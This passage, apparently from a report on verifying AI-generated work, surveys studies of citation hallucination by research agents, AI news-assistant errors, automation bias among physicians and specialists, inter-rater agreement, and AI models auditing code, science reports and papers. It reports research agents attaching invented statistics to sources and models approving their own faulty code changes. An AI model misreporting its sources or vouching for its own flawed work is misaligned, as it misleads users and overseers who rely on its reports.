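Courts are starting to require checks on the sources cited in filings. In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a person must verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to court rules under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Specialised software doesn't remove the need for these checks. In a 2025 study cited by the library, legal research tools that retrieve real documents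 still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. A filing could pass these checks and still omit a case that went the other way.

### Does the source support the claim?

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested the three top-ranked open-source research agents on 20 tasks from a public benchmark. An AI judge decided whether the cited sources supported each sentence in the final reports that needed a citation. Citation recall, the share of these sentences judged to be supported, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

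Each of these agents is a team of AI models. Some search and summarise, others combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each component wrote with what it had received, which allowed them to trace an error to its origin. They sorted errors into four types:

1. Nothing the component received supports the sentence.
2. The sentence relies on material that arrived without a citation.
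3. The component received a citation but dropped it.
4. The sentence has citations, but they don't cover everything in it.

Only the first type is a hallucination. The others are bookkeeping errors, and the claims may well be true. Hallucinations accounted for about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes instead of documents, which readers can't look up, but this doesn't make the claims wrong. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it, and readers are less likely to suspect this error.

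Most components that worked from one document at a time made mistakes in 1–6% of their output, and the worst made mistakes in 15%. AI-Q's researcher, which merged material from several documents, made mistakes in 71% of its sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate trial, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to nearly 70% on 50 questions, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain much of the gain.

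The AI judge also makes errors. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its label matched the human annotators' final label 76% of the time.

### What happens when people ask about the news?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of AI answers about the news. It involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The organisers drew 30 questions from audiences' searches, choosing ones that most of the broadcasters had covered. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, judging each by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant gave it.

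They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy, including misquotation, at 20% and missing context at 14%. Because the journalists rated these separately, the results show how far support, truth and completeness can diverge. These are the shares of each assistant's answers with a significant problem, calculated from the EBU's counts and leaving misquotation aside:

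| Assistant | Sources don't support the claims, or are missing | Inaccurate | Lacks essential context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Ranking the assistants by their citations alone would have given quite a different order from ranking them by factual accuracy. Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest serious inaccuracies. Copilot was among the best on sourcing and the worst on context.

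The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, so they may have been strict. Project teams checked that each significant problem had clear evidence, which would remove false alarms, but the EBU doesn't describe a similar search for problems the journalists missed. Results also varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

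The assistants were already improving then. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%. There doesn't seem to have been another international round, and Advanced Television's July article *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gives the 2025 figures. A Polish press research organisation repeated the study on a small scale, with 60 questions for each of three assistants, and found significant problems in 46% of answers (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*).

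Newer models look much better on a different kind of test. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the top 15 articles each day from six regional BBC services for two weeks in February 2026. An AI model turned them into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as a date or a figure. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%.

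This is consistent with the EBU's findings, because choosing the right date from five options is much easier than writing an answer that is accurate, well sourced and complete. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day trial, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average. They also didn't test whether answers left out anything important.

Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or failed to find a relevant one. When it had the right article, it almost always answered correctly. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. This introduced details that differed from the local reporting, so an answer could match its source and still be wrong about the event.

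When Suzgun and colleagues added a small falsehood to the question, accuracy for chatbots that had scored 88–96% on normal questions dropped to between 19% and 70%. The model that accepted the falsehood most often did so 64% of the time. This matters outside the laboratory because people often misremember details. If the charity worker misremembers the amount of the county's grant and asks how families can claim the $500, the answer may repeat the wrong amount, and a checker who looks only at the application steps could miss it.

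## How reliable are expert reviewers?

Maintainers, mathematicians and journalists gave the final verdict in many of the studies so far, and their verdicts can be unreliable for three reasons. Some reviewers lack the knowledge to see a fault, because expertise is narrower than the name of a field suggests. A housing analyst who checks the charity's list of cold homes may know a lot about insulation but nothing about meters. Others have the knowledge but miss the fault because they are tired or trust a machine that is usually right. Sometimes two competent reviewers disagree because they want different things from the work, although neither has made a mistake. Rest won't make up for missing knowledge, and neither rest nor training will settle a disagreement about goals, such as whether an empty flat belongs on the list.

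### Specialists checking their own fields

*DeepFact*, published in March 2026, describes a test of how well specialists check AI-written research reports. A team led by Yukun Huang recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each student wrote six research questions in their speciality, and deep research agents wrote reports answering them. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and judged about 40 important or risky sentences from each.

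The team knew the answers for about a quarter of these claims. Most of the known claims were planted errors, which the team made by altering genuine sentences to copy real agent mistakes, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The rest were narrow, true claims that a model and then a person had checked against the cited source. The specialists knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the known claims correctly.

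The 60.8% mostly reflects recall, the share of real faults that a reviewer catches, because 120 of the 143 known claims were false. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they wrongly rejected. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported, and a reviewer who gives a text the benefit of the doubt will do better on those, so the 39% error rate doesn't apply to everything specialists read.

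An earlier pilot suggests some reasons for the low score. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a report about connecting models to search, although both topics belong to the same small field. Professors often noticed fewer details than students who were still reading the latest papers. Reviewers' attention also faded over long sessions, since a report can contain hundreds of claims and checking a hard claim can take hours. The team gave no error rates for these observations.

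### Audit-then-score

A benchmark normally treats the experts' labels as final, so a model loses a point whenever it is right and the expert is wrong. Huang's team proposed a procedure called audit-then-score, which lets the model contest a label first:

1. Experts label each claim, and their labels become the current answers.
2. A model checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a current answer, it submits its own verdict with reasons and evidence.
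3. An auditor compares the two cases and changes the answer only if the model's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the benchmark, and the model gets its score against that version.

The specialists' unaided work was the first round. In three more rounds they acted as auditors, each time with a stronger model as the challenger. They didn't know how good the models were, and the team told them that both the models and their own earlier labels contained errors. Accuracy on the known claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. As disputes became rarer, the number of claims the specialists had to judge fell from all 621 in the test set in the first round to 182 in the last. The three audit rounds together took about a third of the total expert time.

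### Did the experts improve, or did the models?

The results of the first audit round, converted here from percentages to claims, help to answer this:

| Expert at first | Model | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

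The specialists began with 87 right answers and ended with 115, a gain of 28. The model alone got 104 right, so the specialists would have gained 17 by copying it. The model's accuracy could therefore account for about 60% of the improvement. The other 11 correct answers gained came from the specialists' ability to tell good objections from bad ones. They accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and rejected 19 of the 23 objections that would have misled them.

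The later gains probably came more from the models. When the team replaced the human auditors with AI models, a strong model auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak one auditing a strong one. The team concludes that performance was limited by the available evidence rather than the auditor's skill, so a stronger challenger helps mainly by finding more evidence.

Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The specialists saw the same claims in each round, and no round had them recheck the claims without a model, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The audits may also have made them more suspicious in general, which would raise their score because most of the claims were false. Suspicion can't explain all of the gain, though, because to score 90.9% they must have accepted at least 10 of the 23 true claims.

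The experiment gives good evidence that specialists do better with a capable challenger than alone. It doesn't show that judging disputes would help as much if the challenger were poor. The method also misses mistakes that the expert and the model share, such as the 16 claims both got wrong, because those mistakes never become disputes.

### Errors that physicians sent to patients

DeepFact's specialists were looking for errors in difficult material. In everyday work, people review routine drafts from a tool they have come to rely on. Biro and colleagues studied this situation in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians, each of whom reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

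- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least another fifth edited it but left the error in, so a record of edits doesn't prove that anyone checked the content. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

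Biro and colleagues suspect that the drafts' general quality made the physicians less vigilant. The study can't confirm this, because every physician worked from a draft, and some might have missed the ketoacidosis without one. Physicians also leave things out when they write without AI. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of six emergency physicians, in which an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes found six with something missing. The notes that the physicians had written by hand for the same cases lacked the same item 58% of the time. The audit also found one invented procedure, which five of the physicians removed when they edited the draft and the least experienced left in.

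*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This is surprising, because missing material ought to be harder to spot than a false statement. In legal work, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the only way to find an omitted court ruling is to do the research again. The physicians likely did as well on omissions partly because a patient's message is short, so reading it redoes most of the work. A lawyer who has read a 40-page brief would still have most of the research to redo.

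### What wrong advice does to professionals

Experiments that deliberately give professionals wrong advice can separate the machine's influence from ordinary mistakes. One of the largest effects comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

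| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost nearly half its accuracy. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a working product, which might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways.

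Training in using AI doesn't remove the effect either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did. One group got sound suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors inserted. The second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse.

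The damage is sometimes smaller. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered accuracy on a professional dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%. Accuracy fell further among non-experts judging art, from 51.2% to 34.0%. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who hadn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about what happens in the rare cases when the assessment is badly wrong.

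Telling reviewers to be more sceptical has a drawback, because they also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right.

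Reviewers need to tell good advice from bad, and this ability is difficult to improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it 39% of the time when it was wrong, but also 28% of the time when it was right. They followed correct advice between 68% and 77% of the time, depending on how it was displayed, but the display that produced the 77% figure also led them to catch fewer errors (35% instead of 44%). The richer displays changed how much participants trusted the AI but did not make them better at judging its advice.

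A trial of warnings had a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Unlike general advice, a warning about a particular case can show reviewers where to be sceptical. But the physicians saw the benchmark accuracy and the traffic lights together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

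### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If one expert is unreliable, an obvious check is to ask a second and see whether they agree. But two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never look at the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two reviewers reached with the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each of them accepts:

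κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 outputs:

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Ana rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

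They agree on 85 outputs, so pₒ is 0.85. Ana accepts 90% of the outputs and Ben 85%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the outputs and both would reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 78%, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

Most of the 85% comes from outputs that neither reviewer rejected. Of the 20 outputs that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only five. For someone who wants to know which outputs are faulty, 0.32 is the less misleading figure.

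Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the reviewers. If Ana and Ben had each accepted half of the outputs and still agreed on 85, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. So a low kappa on a batch with few faults may not mean that the reviewers are careless, and publishing the whole table helps.

In Song's study, three emergency specialists scored discharge notes without knowing who or what had written them. On a related measure of agreement, they reached 0.62 for conciseness but only 0.39 for correctness, even though correctness sounds more factual. A similar effect may explain this. Average correctness scores were above 4 out of 5 for every type of note, so the notes may have differed little in correctness.

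Some disagreement is about the standard itself. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged, GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and five mathematicians never settled whether one of Aletheia's proofs had left out too much. Writing the standard down can help. Fox and colleagues needed to grade how serious it was to leave a given fact out of a medical note. Two AI models grading without written criteria reached a kappa of 0.18, and two graders with a rubric reached 0.66. The second pair used different models and a larger set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. But when a clinician from outside the study applied the rubric to 12 findings, nine grades matched exactly and the other three were one grade off.

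### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Two reviewers can agree because they share a mistake. If both learned the same outdated vaccination advice, they will approve the same outdated draft, and their kappa could be 1.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two physicians each miss two-thirds of faulty drafts, as Biro's did on average, and their misses are independent. They will both miss 44% of the faulty drafts and both catch 11%, so when they agree on a faulty draft, they are wrong about four times out of five. A second reviewer still helps, because at least one of the two catches 56% of the faulty drafts, compared with 33% for one physician. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because some faults are hard for everybody to spot.

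The gain disappears if the second reviewer defers to the first. In the Huang team's pilot, second reviewers from a slightly different speciality often went along with the main reviewer because they weren't confident enough to object, which raised agreement without improving accuracy.

### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to hide from reviewers whether a person or an AI produced the work, as METR and GDPval both did. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes some evidence that labels matter. In one study of replies to patients, those labelled as human scored higher for empathy than those labelled as a chatbot's. In another, 1,455 people were slightly less satisfied with a reply when told that AI had helped to write it. Blinding also seems feasible, since lay readers in two studies identified the author correctly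 only 59% and 65% of the time. But these studies mostly tested judgements of tone by people outside medicine. Blinding removes prejudice for or against machines, but there is little reason to expect it to help a tired physician notice a blood clot.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first did better by 8.9 points. However, this AI scored about 87% by itself, so following it was usually a good idea, and the trial doesn't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. DeepFact's specialists, who had committed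 to an answer beforehand, resisted 83% of the model's wrong challenges, far more than the radiologists did with wrong suggestions. But the tasks were very different, and the specialists also had written reasons to examine.

The stronger argument for having reviewers reach a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is that it shows what the AI changed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. Across 1,300 assessments, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. Keeping the reviewer's answer from the AI also matters, because the AI may repeat that answer and appear to confirm it. When Everett and colleagues let the AI see the clinician's three diagnoses, its own analysis included all three in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it worked first.

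Planted errors are the most direct way to measure a reviewer's recall, and both DeepFact and Biro's study depend on them. There is less evidence that planting errors makes reviewers more careful. DeepFact's specialists knew about the hidden tests, had money at stake and still did badly. The planted errors also have to be fair and realistic. Huang's team modelled its errors on real ones and later showed them to the specialists, who agreed with the intended answer 99.3% of the time. In live work, someone has to make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

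Some evidence supports matching reviewers closely to the material. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered 66% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 76% for people recruited online. The tutors did better, but not well enough to rely on. A team also can't just ask reviewers what they are good at, because DeepFact's specialists had chosen their own reports and were highly confident in their answers. Better guides are probably whether reviewers have recently worked on the exact topic and how well they catch planted errors.

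Adjudication, in which someone decides between conflicting verdicts, has the best results of the five in DeepFact, but only if it covers most of the conflicts. Huang's team calculated that accuracy would have ended at 76.2% instead of 90.9% if the specialists had judged only a random quarter of the conflicts in each round. With three-quarters, it would have reached 89.5%, so a team short of time can skip some. Requiring a second auditor, an AI, to approve each change made little difference, raising accuracy by about 2 points in one round and lowering it by 0.7 in the next.

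Reviewers who all make the same mistake won't disagree about it, so it makes sense to also give the adjudicator some outputs on which everyone agreed. The adjudicator shouldn't settle some disputes. If two reviewers disagree about whether to list homes that are cold by choice, the charity should decide.

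## Can AI models do the auditing?

Checking one hard claim can take a specialist hours, so giving the job to a second AI model is appealing. In DeepFact, models helped by challenging experts' verdicts, but the experts still made the decisions. A model auditing alone has to find the faults itself and avoid flagging sound work.

### Setting up a model auditor

Anyone who sets up a model auditor has four choices to make. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, describes how a system called CrossAudit makes them when the output is a computer program:

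- What the auditor sees. It reads the specification, the program and the tests that came with the task.
- What its instructions are. A rulebook tells it what to look for. It grades each finding as a blocker, which is serious enough to stop the output, or as advisory.
- How many readings it makes. Each reading starts afresh. A model's answers can vary, so a later reading may find what an earlier one missed.
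- Which rule turns findings into a verdict. In Dong's experiments, a program counts as flagged if any reading produces a blocker.

In everyday use, CrossAudit leaves the final verdict to ordinary code. Before the auditing model reads anything, software runs the checks it can settle by itself, such as whether a file exists or a quantity has a unit. A failed check blocks the output, whatever the auditing model reports. If only the auditing model reports a blocking problem, the project's settings determine whether the output is blocked or the problem goes to a person. The model that wrote the output then gets up to three rounds to revise it. CrossAudit also requires the writing and auditing models to come from different companies.

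### Why recall needs a false-positive rate

An auditor that rejects everything catches every fault, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. Dong measured both on short Python problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two sets of solutions to 540 problems, with some tests visible and others hidden for marking. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 110 failed the hidden ones and 910 passed them. GPT-5.6 Terra then audited the 110 defective programs and a random 150 of the correct ones.

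A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% (range 20–41%), but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs (range 10–22%). Both ranges are wide. The 30% applies only to defects that had survived one set of tests, and those are probably harder to spot than most.

If the auditor had read all 1,020 programs, at those rates it would have flagged about 33 defective programs and 146 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in five would have pointed to a defective program. Among the programs it didn't flag, 9.2% would still have been defective, compared with 10.8% of all the programs. A clean report from this auditor is therefore almost no evidence that a program is correct.

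Other set-ups gave very different results on the same programs:

| Auditor | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three model families, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting only blockers | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

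The two Sonnet rows come from the same readings. Sonnet reported a problem in most of the defective programs but rarely marked it as blocking, so its recall rose from one of the worst figures to the best when non-blocking findings were also counted.

Instructions have a large effect too. Adding one sentence to the rulebook, an instruction to find what the visible tests didn't cover, raised recall by 30.9 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 20.7. In a separate test, each program carried out one step of a scientific problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because they did only one step. Naming the step in the instructions cut this to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often wrongly judge that correct code fails its requirements,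 and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

Some of the auditor's apparent mistakes come from flaws in the tests. A program counts as "correct" here if it passes the hidden tests, which may miss a fault. The first three model families missed 57 defective programs on every reading. Two AI raters thought that in 44 of those cases the specification didn't settle what the hidden tests required, so careful reading couldn't have revealed the expected answer. The underspecified tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have the same problem.

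Dong is an independent researcher and the study's only author. AI models made every rating, and one of the raters was the agent that had designed the studies. Dong registered the plans for the main measurements before making any model calls, but the any-finding comparison was exploratory, and the classification of the 57 missed programs came after the results.

### Consistent errors in science reports

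Dong also tested CrossAudit on scientific results. Dong built small packages from 74 correct programs, each with the program, a log of its run, a results file and a report. The report gave the source of every number in it so that software could trace the number. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package.

The source-tracing checks caught all 49 copies in which the report, results file and log no longer agreed with one another. They caught none of the other 25, in which all three documents gave the same wrong number, off by 5% or by a factor of 1,000. The checks would also pass a report in which the charity had copied 10,000 kilowatt-hours from its script's output.

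The model auditor flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the program. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Dong later read the findings and judged that 21 were sound and two were based on wrong calculations.

The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 packages that were meant to be clean. On a later reading, Dong found that eight of those flags were correct, because the packages contained faults Dong hadn't meant to include, such as a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. Counting all 12 flags as false positives would give a rate of 16%, so anyone measuring that rate should first check whether the flags are correct.

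These programs were small enough for a model to work through without running them, and it might do much worse on large ones. Rerunning the program avoids relying on a model's arithmetic, but in this study rerunning missed four faults, all in numbers so close to zero that the change fell within the comparison's standard tolerance.

Rules and models also complemented each other on data tables. Dong planted faults in 140 extracts from four physical-science datasets and left another 140 clean. Rules written from the datasets' documentation caught 92 of the faulty extracts, an AI model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The rules flagged no clean extracts and the model flagged four.

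In one extract, Dong had converted an average atomic radius to the wrong unit. The model flagged the average of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii differ by as much as 135 picometres. However, it missed all 20 extracts with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled column. Those faults can be found only by comparing many rows.

### Errors planted in research papers

A published paper is longer than Dong's packages and often comes with no program to rerun. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

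The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of its preregistration and a statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about this.

Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and more than 400 of them matched no planted error. Some may describe real faults in the original papers and others may be false alarms, but nobody checked. Systems that commented more also tended to catch more planted errors, so the ranking may partly reflect how many comments each one made. Litvak used an AI model to match comments to planted errors and only spot-checked the results.

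In an earlier study, *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker in which GPT-5 lists a paper's mistakes and then reviews the list to remove false alarms. The checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 published AI papers. The researchers examined each one and confirmed 263, or 83%. They considered about a third of the confirmed mistakes potentially serious enough to affect results or mislead readers. In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors.

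Two choices by Bianchi and colleagues help explain the 83%. They limited the checker to mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and they chose papers in which the checker had already reported something potentially serious. A checker that also commented on weak methods would probably produce more flags that experts dispute.

### Why models miss what isn't there

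Fox and colleagues studied omissions more closely, using clinical notes and transcripts of the consultations behind them. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one fault. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. An AI judge read the transcript and scored each note.

The study tested eight designs for the judge and measured how often each gave the faulty copy a lower score than the sound note, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The judges got 79–94% when the copy contained something false, but only 50–63% when something was missing.

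The results were worse when the judge saw only one note, as it does in real use. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The obvious remedies didn't help much. When Fox and colleagues told a yes-or-no judge to look for missing information as well as false statements, it flagged 40% of the incomplete notes, up from 10%, but also 32% of the complete notes, up from 9%. Asking for a score made the judge flag fewer notes without making it more accurate, and combining eight judgments added little. Automatic prompt rewriting produced versions that seemed better, but the gains disappeared on new notes.

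Fox and colleagues favour the explanation that a judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to compare. They therefore had a model first list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether each one appears in the note. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

This system caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt telling the model to make the same list and check it caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. The advantage of the more expensive system is that it names the missing fact, such as an antibiotic allergy, so a clinician can check it quickly.

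The rule for combining the answers also mattered. A typical list has about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changes the share that the note covers. On one set of notes, a threshold on that share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same answers, with no more false alarms.

Even the better method misses most omissions, especially when the note still mentions the fact under another heading. It caught four of 57 such cases, and the more expensive system caught none. On real notes from commercial products, which leave out far more, false alarms rose to 22% for the system that names facts and 44% for the single prompt. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with omissions at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a team would have to set the threshold using its own notes. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs AI judges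 of this kind.

The remedy also needs a source for the list. The transcript of a consultation can serve as that source, but for a text like the charity's briefing on heating grants, someone still has to decide what belongs on the list.

### When a model grades nearly as well as experts

The evidence from Google DeepMind's MKA benchmark is much more favourable. Its 200 professional tasks involve files such as blueprints, maps and X-rays. For each task, an expert wrote a rubric, with 71 criteria on average. An AI grader, GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, inspects their appearance and contents, and passes or fails each criterion.

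In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded the outputs from 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced them. An AI grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of the criteria, while the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. The AI grader caught 92.9% of the failures and wrongly failed 2.1% of the sound items.

The difference from Dong's 30.0% and 16.0% comes largely from what the grader has to work out. Each MKA criterion states the expected value, the permitted margin or the required feature, so the grader doesn't need to solve the task and doesn't receive its original files. The expert who spent three to eight hours preparing the task had already solved it, and with it the oracle problem, before the model began.

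Even so, a 3.8% error rate would mean two or three wrong verdicts on an output with 71 criteria. The experts mainly graded the more important criteria, so the error rate for small formatting points could be different. If the rubric specified the wrong unit, the grader would still grade against it.

Agreement is lower when the right answer is a matter of judgement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader score answers to open-ended business-school questions. On ten answers that three people also graded, the correlation between AI and human scores was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The human graders wrote their own rubrics and often disagreed among themselves, so some of their disagreement with the AI reflects different standards. They still rated 96% of the AI's scores as acceptable or mostly acceptable.

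As Patel and colleagues point out, an answer can also meet every criterion on a rubric and still contain false statements.

### Do auditors from different companies make different mistakes?

CrossAudit requires the auditing model to come from a different company than the model that wrote the output, because otherwise the auditor may share the writer's blind spots or favour its work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) gives some reason to worry about self-review. In it, ten models updated old code and then judged whether their own changes had altered what the code did. They approved 83 of the 262 changes that had altered it (32%). Five of the models missed almost none of their own errors, but the other five missed between 20% and all of them.

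A different model isn't automatically a better reviewer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version. These are the shares of problems solved correctly:

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
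| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

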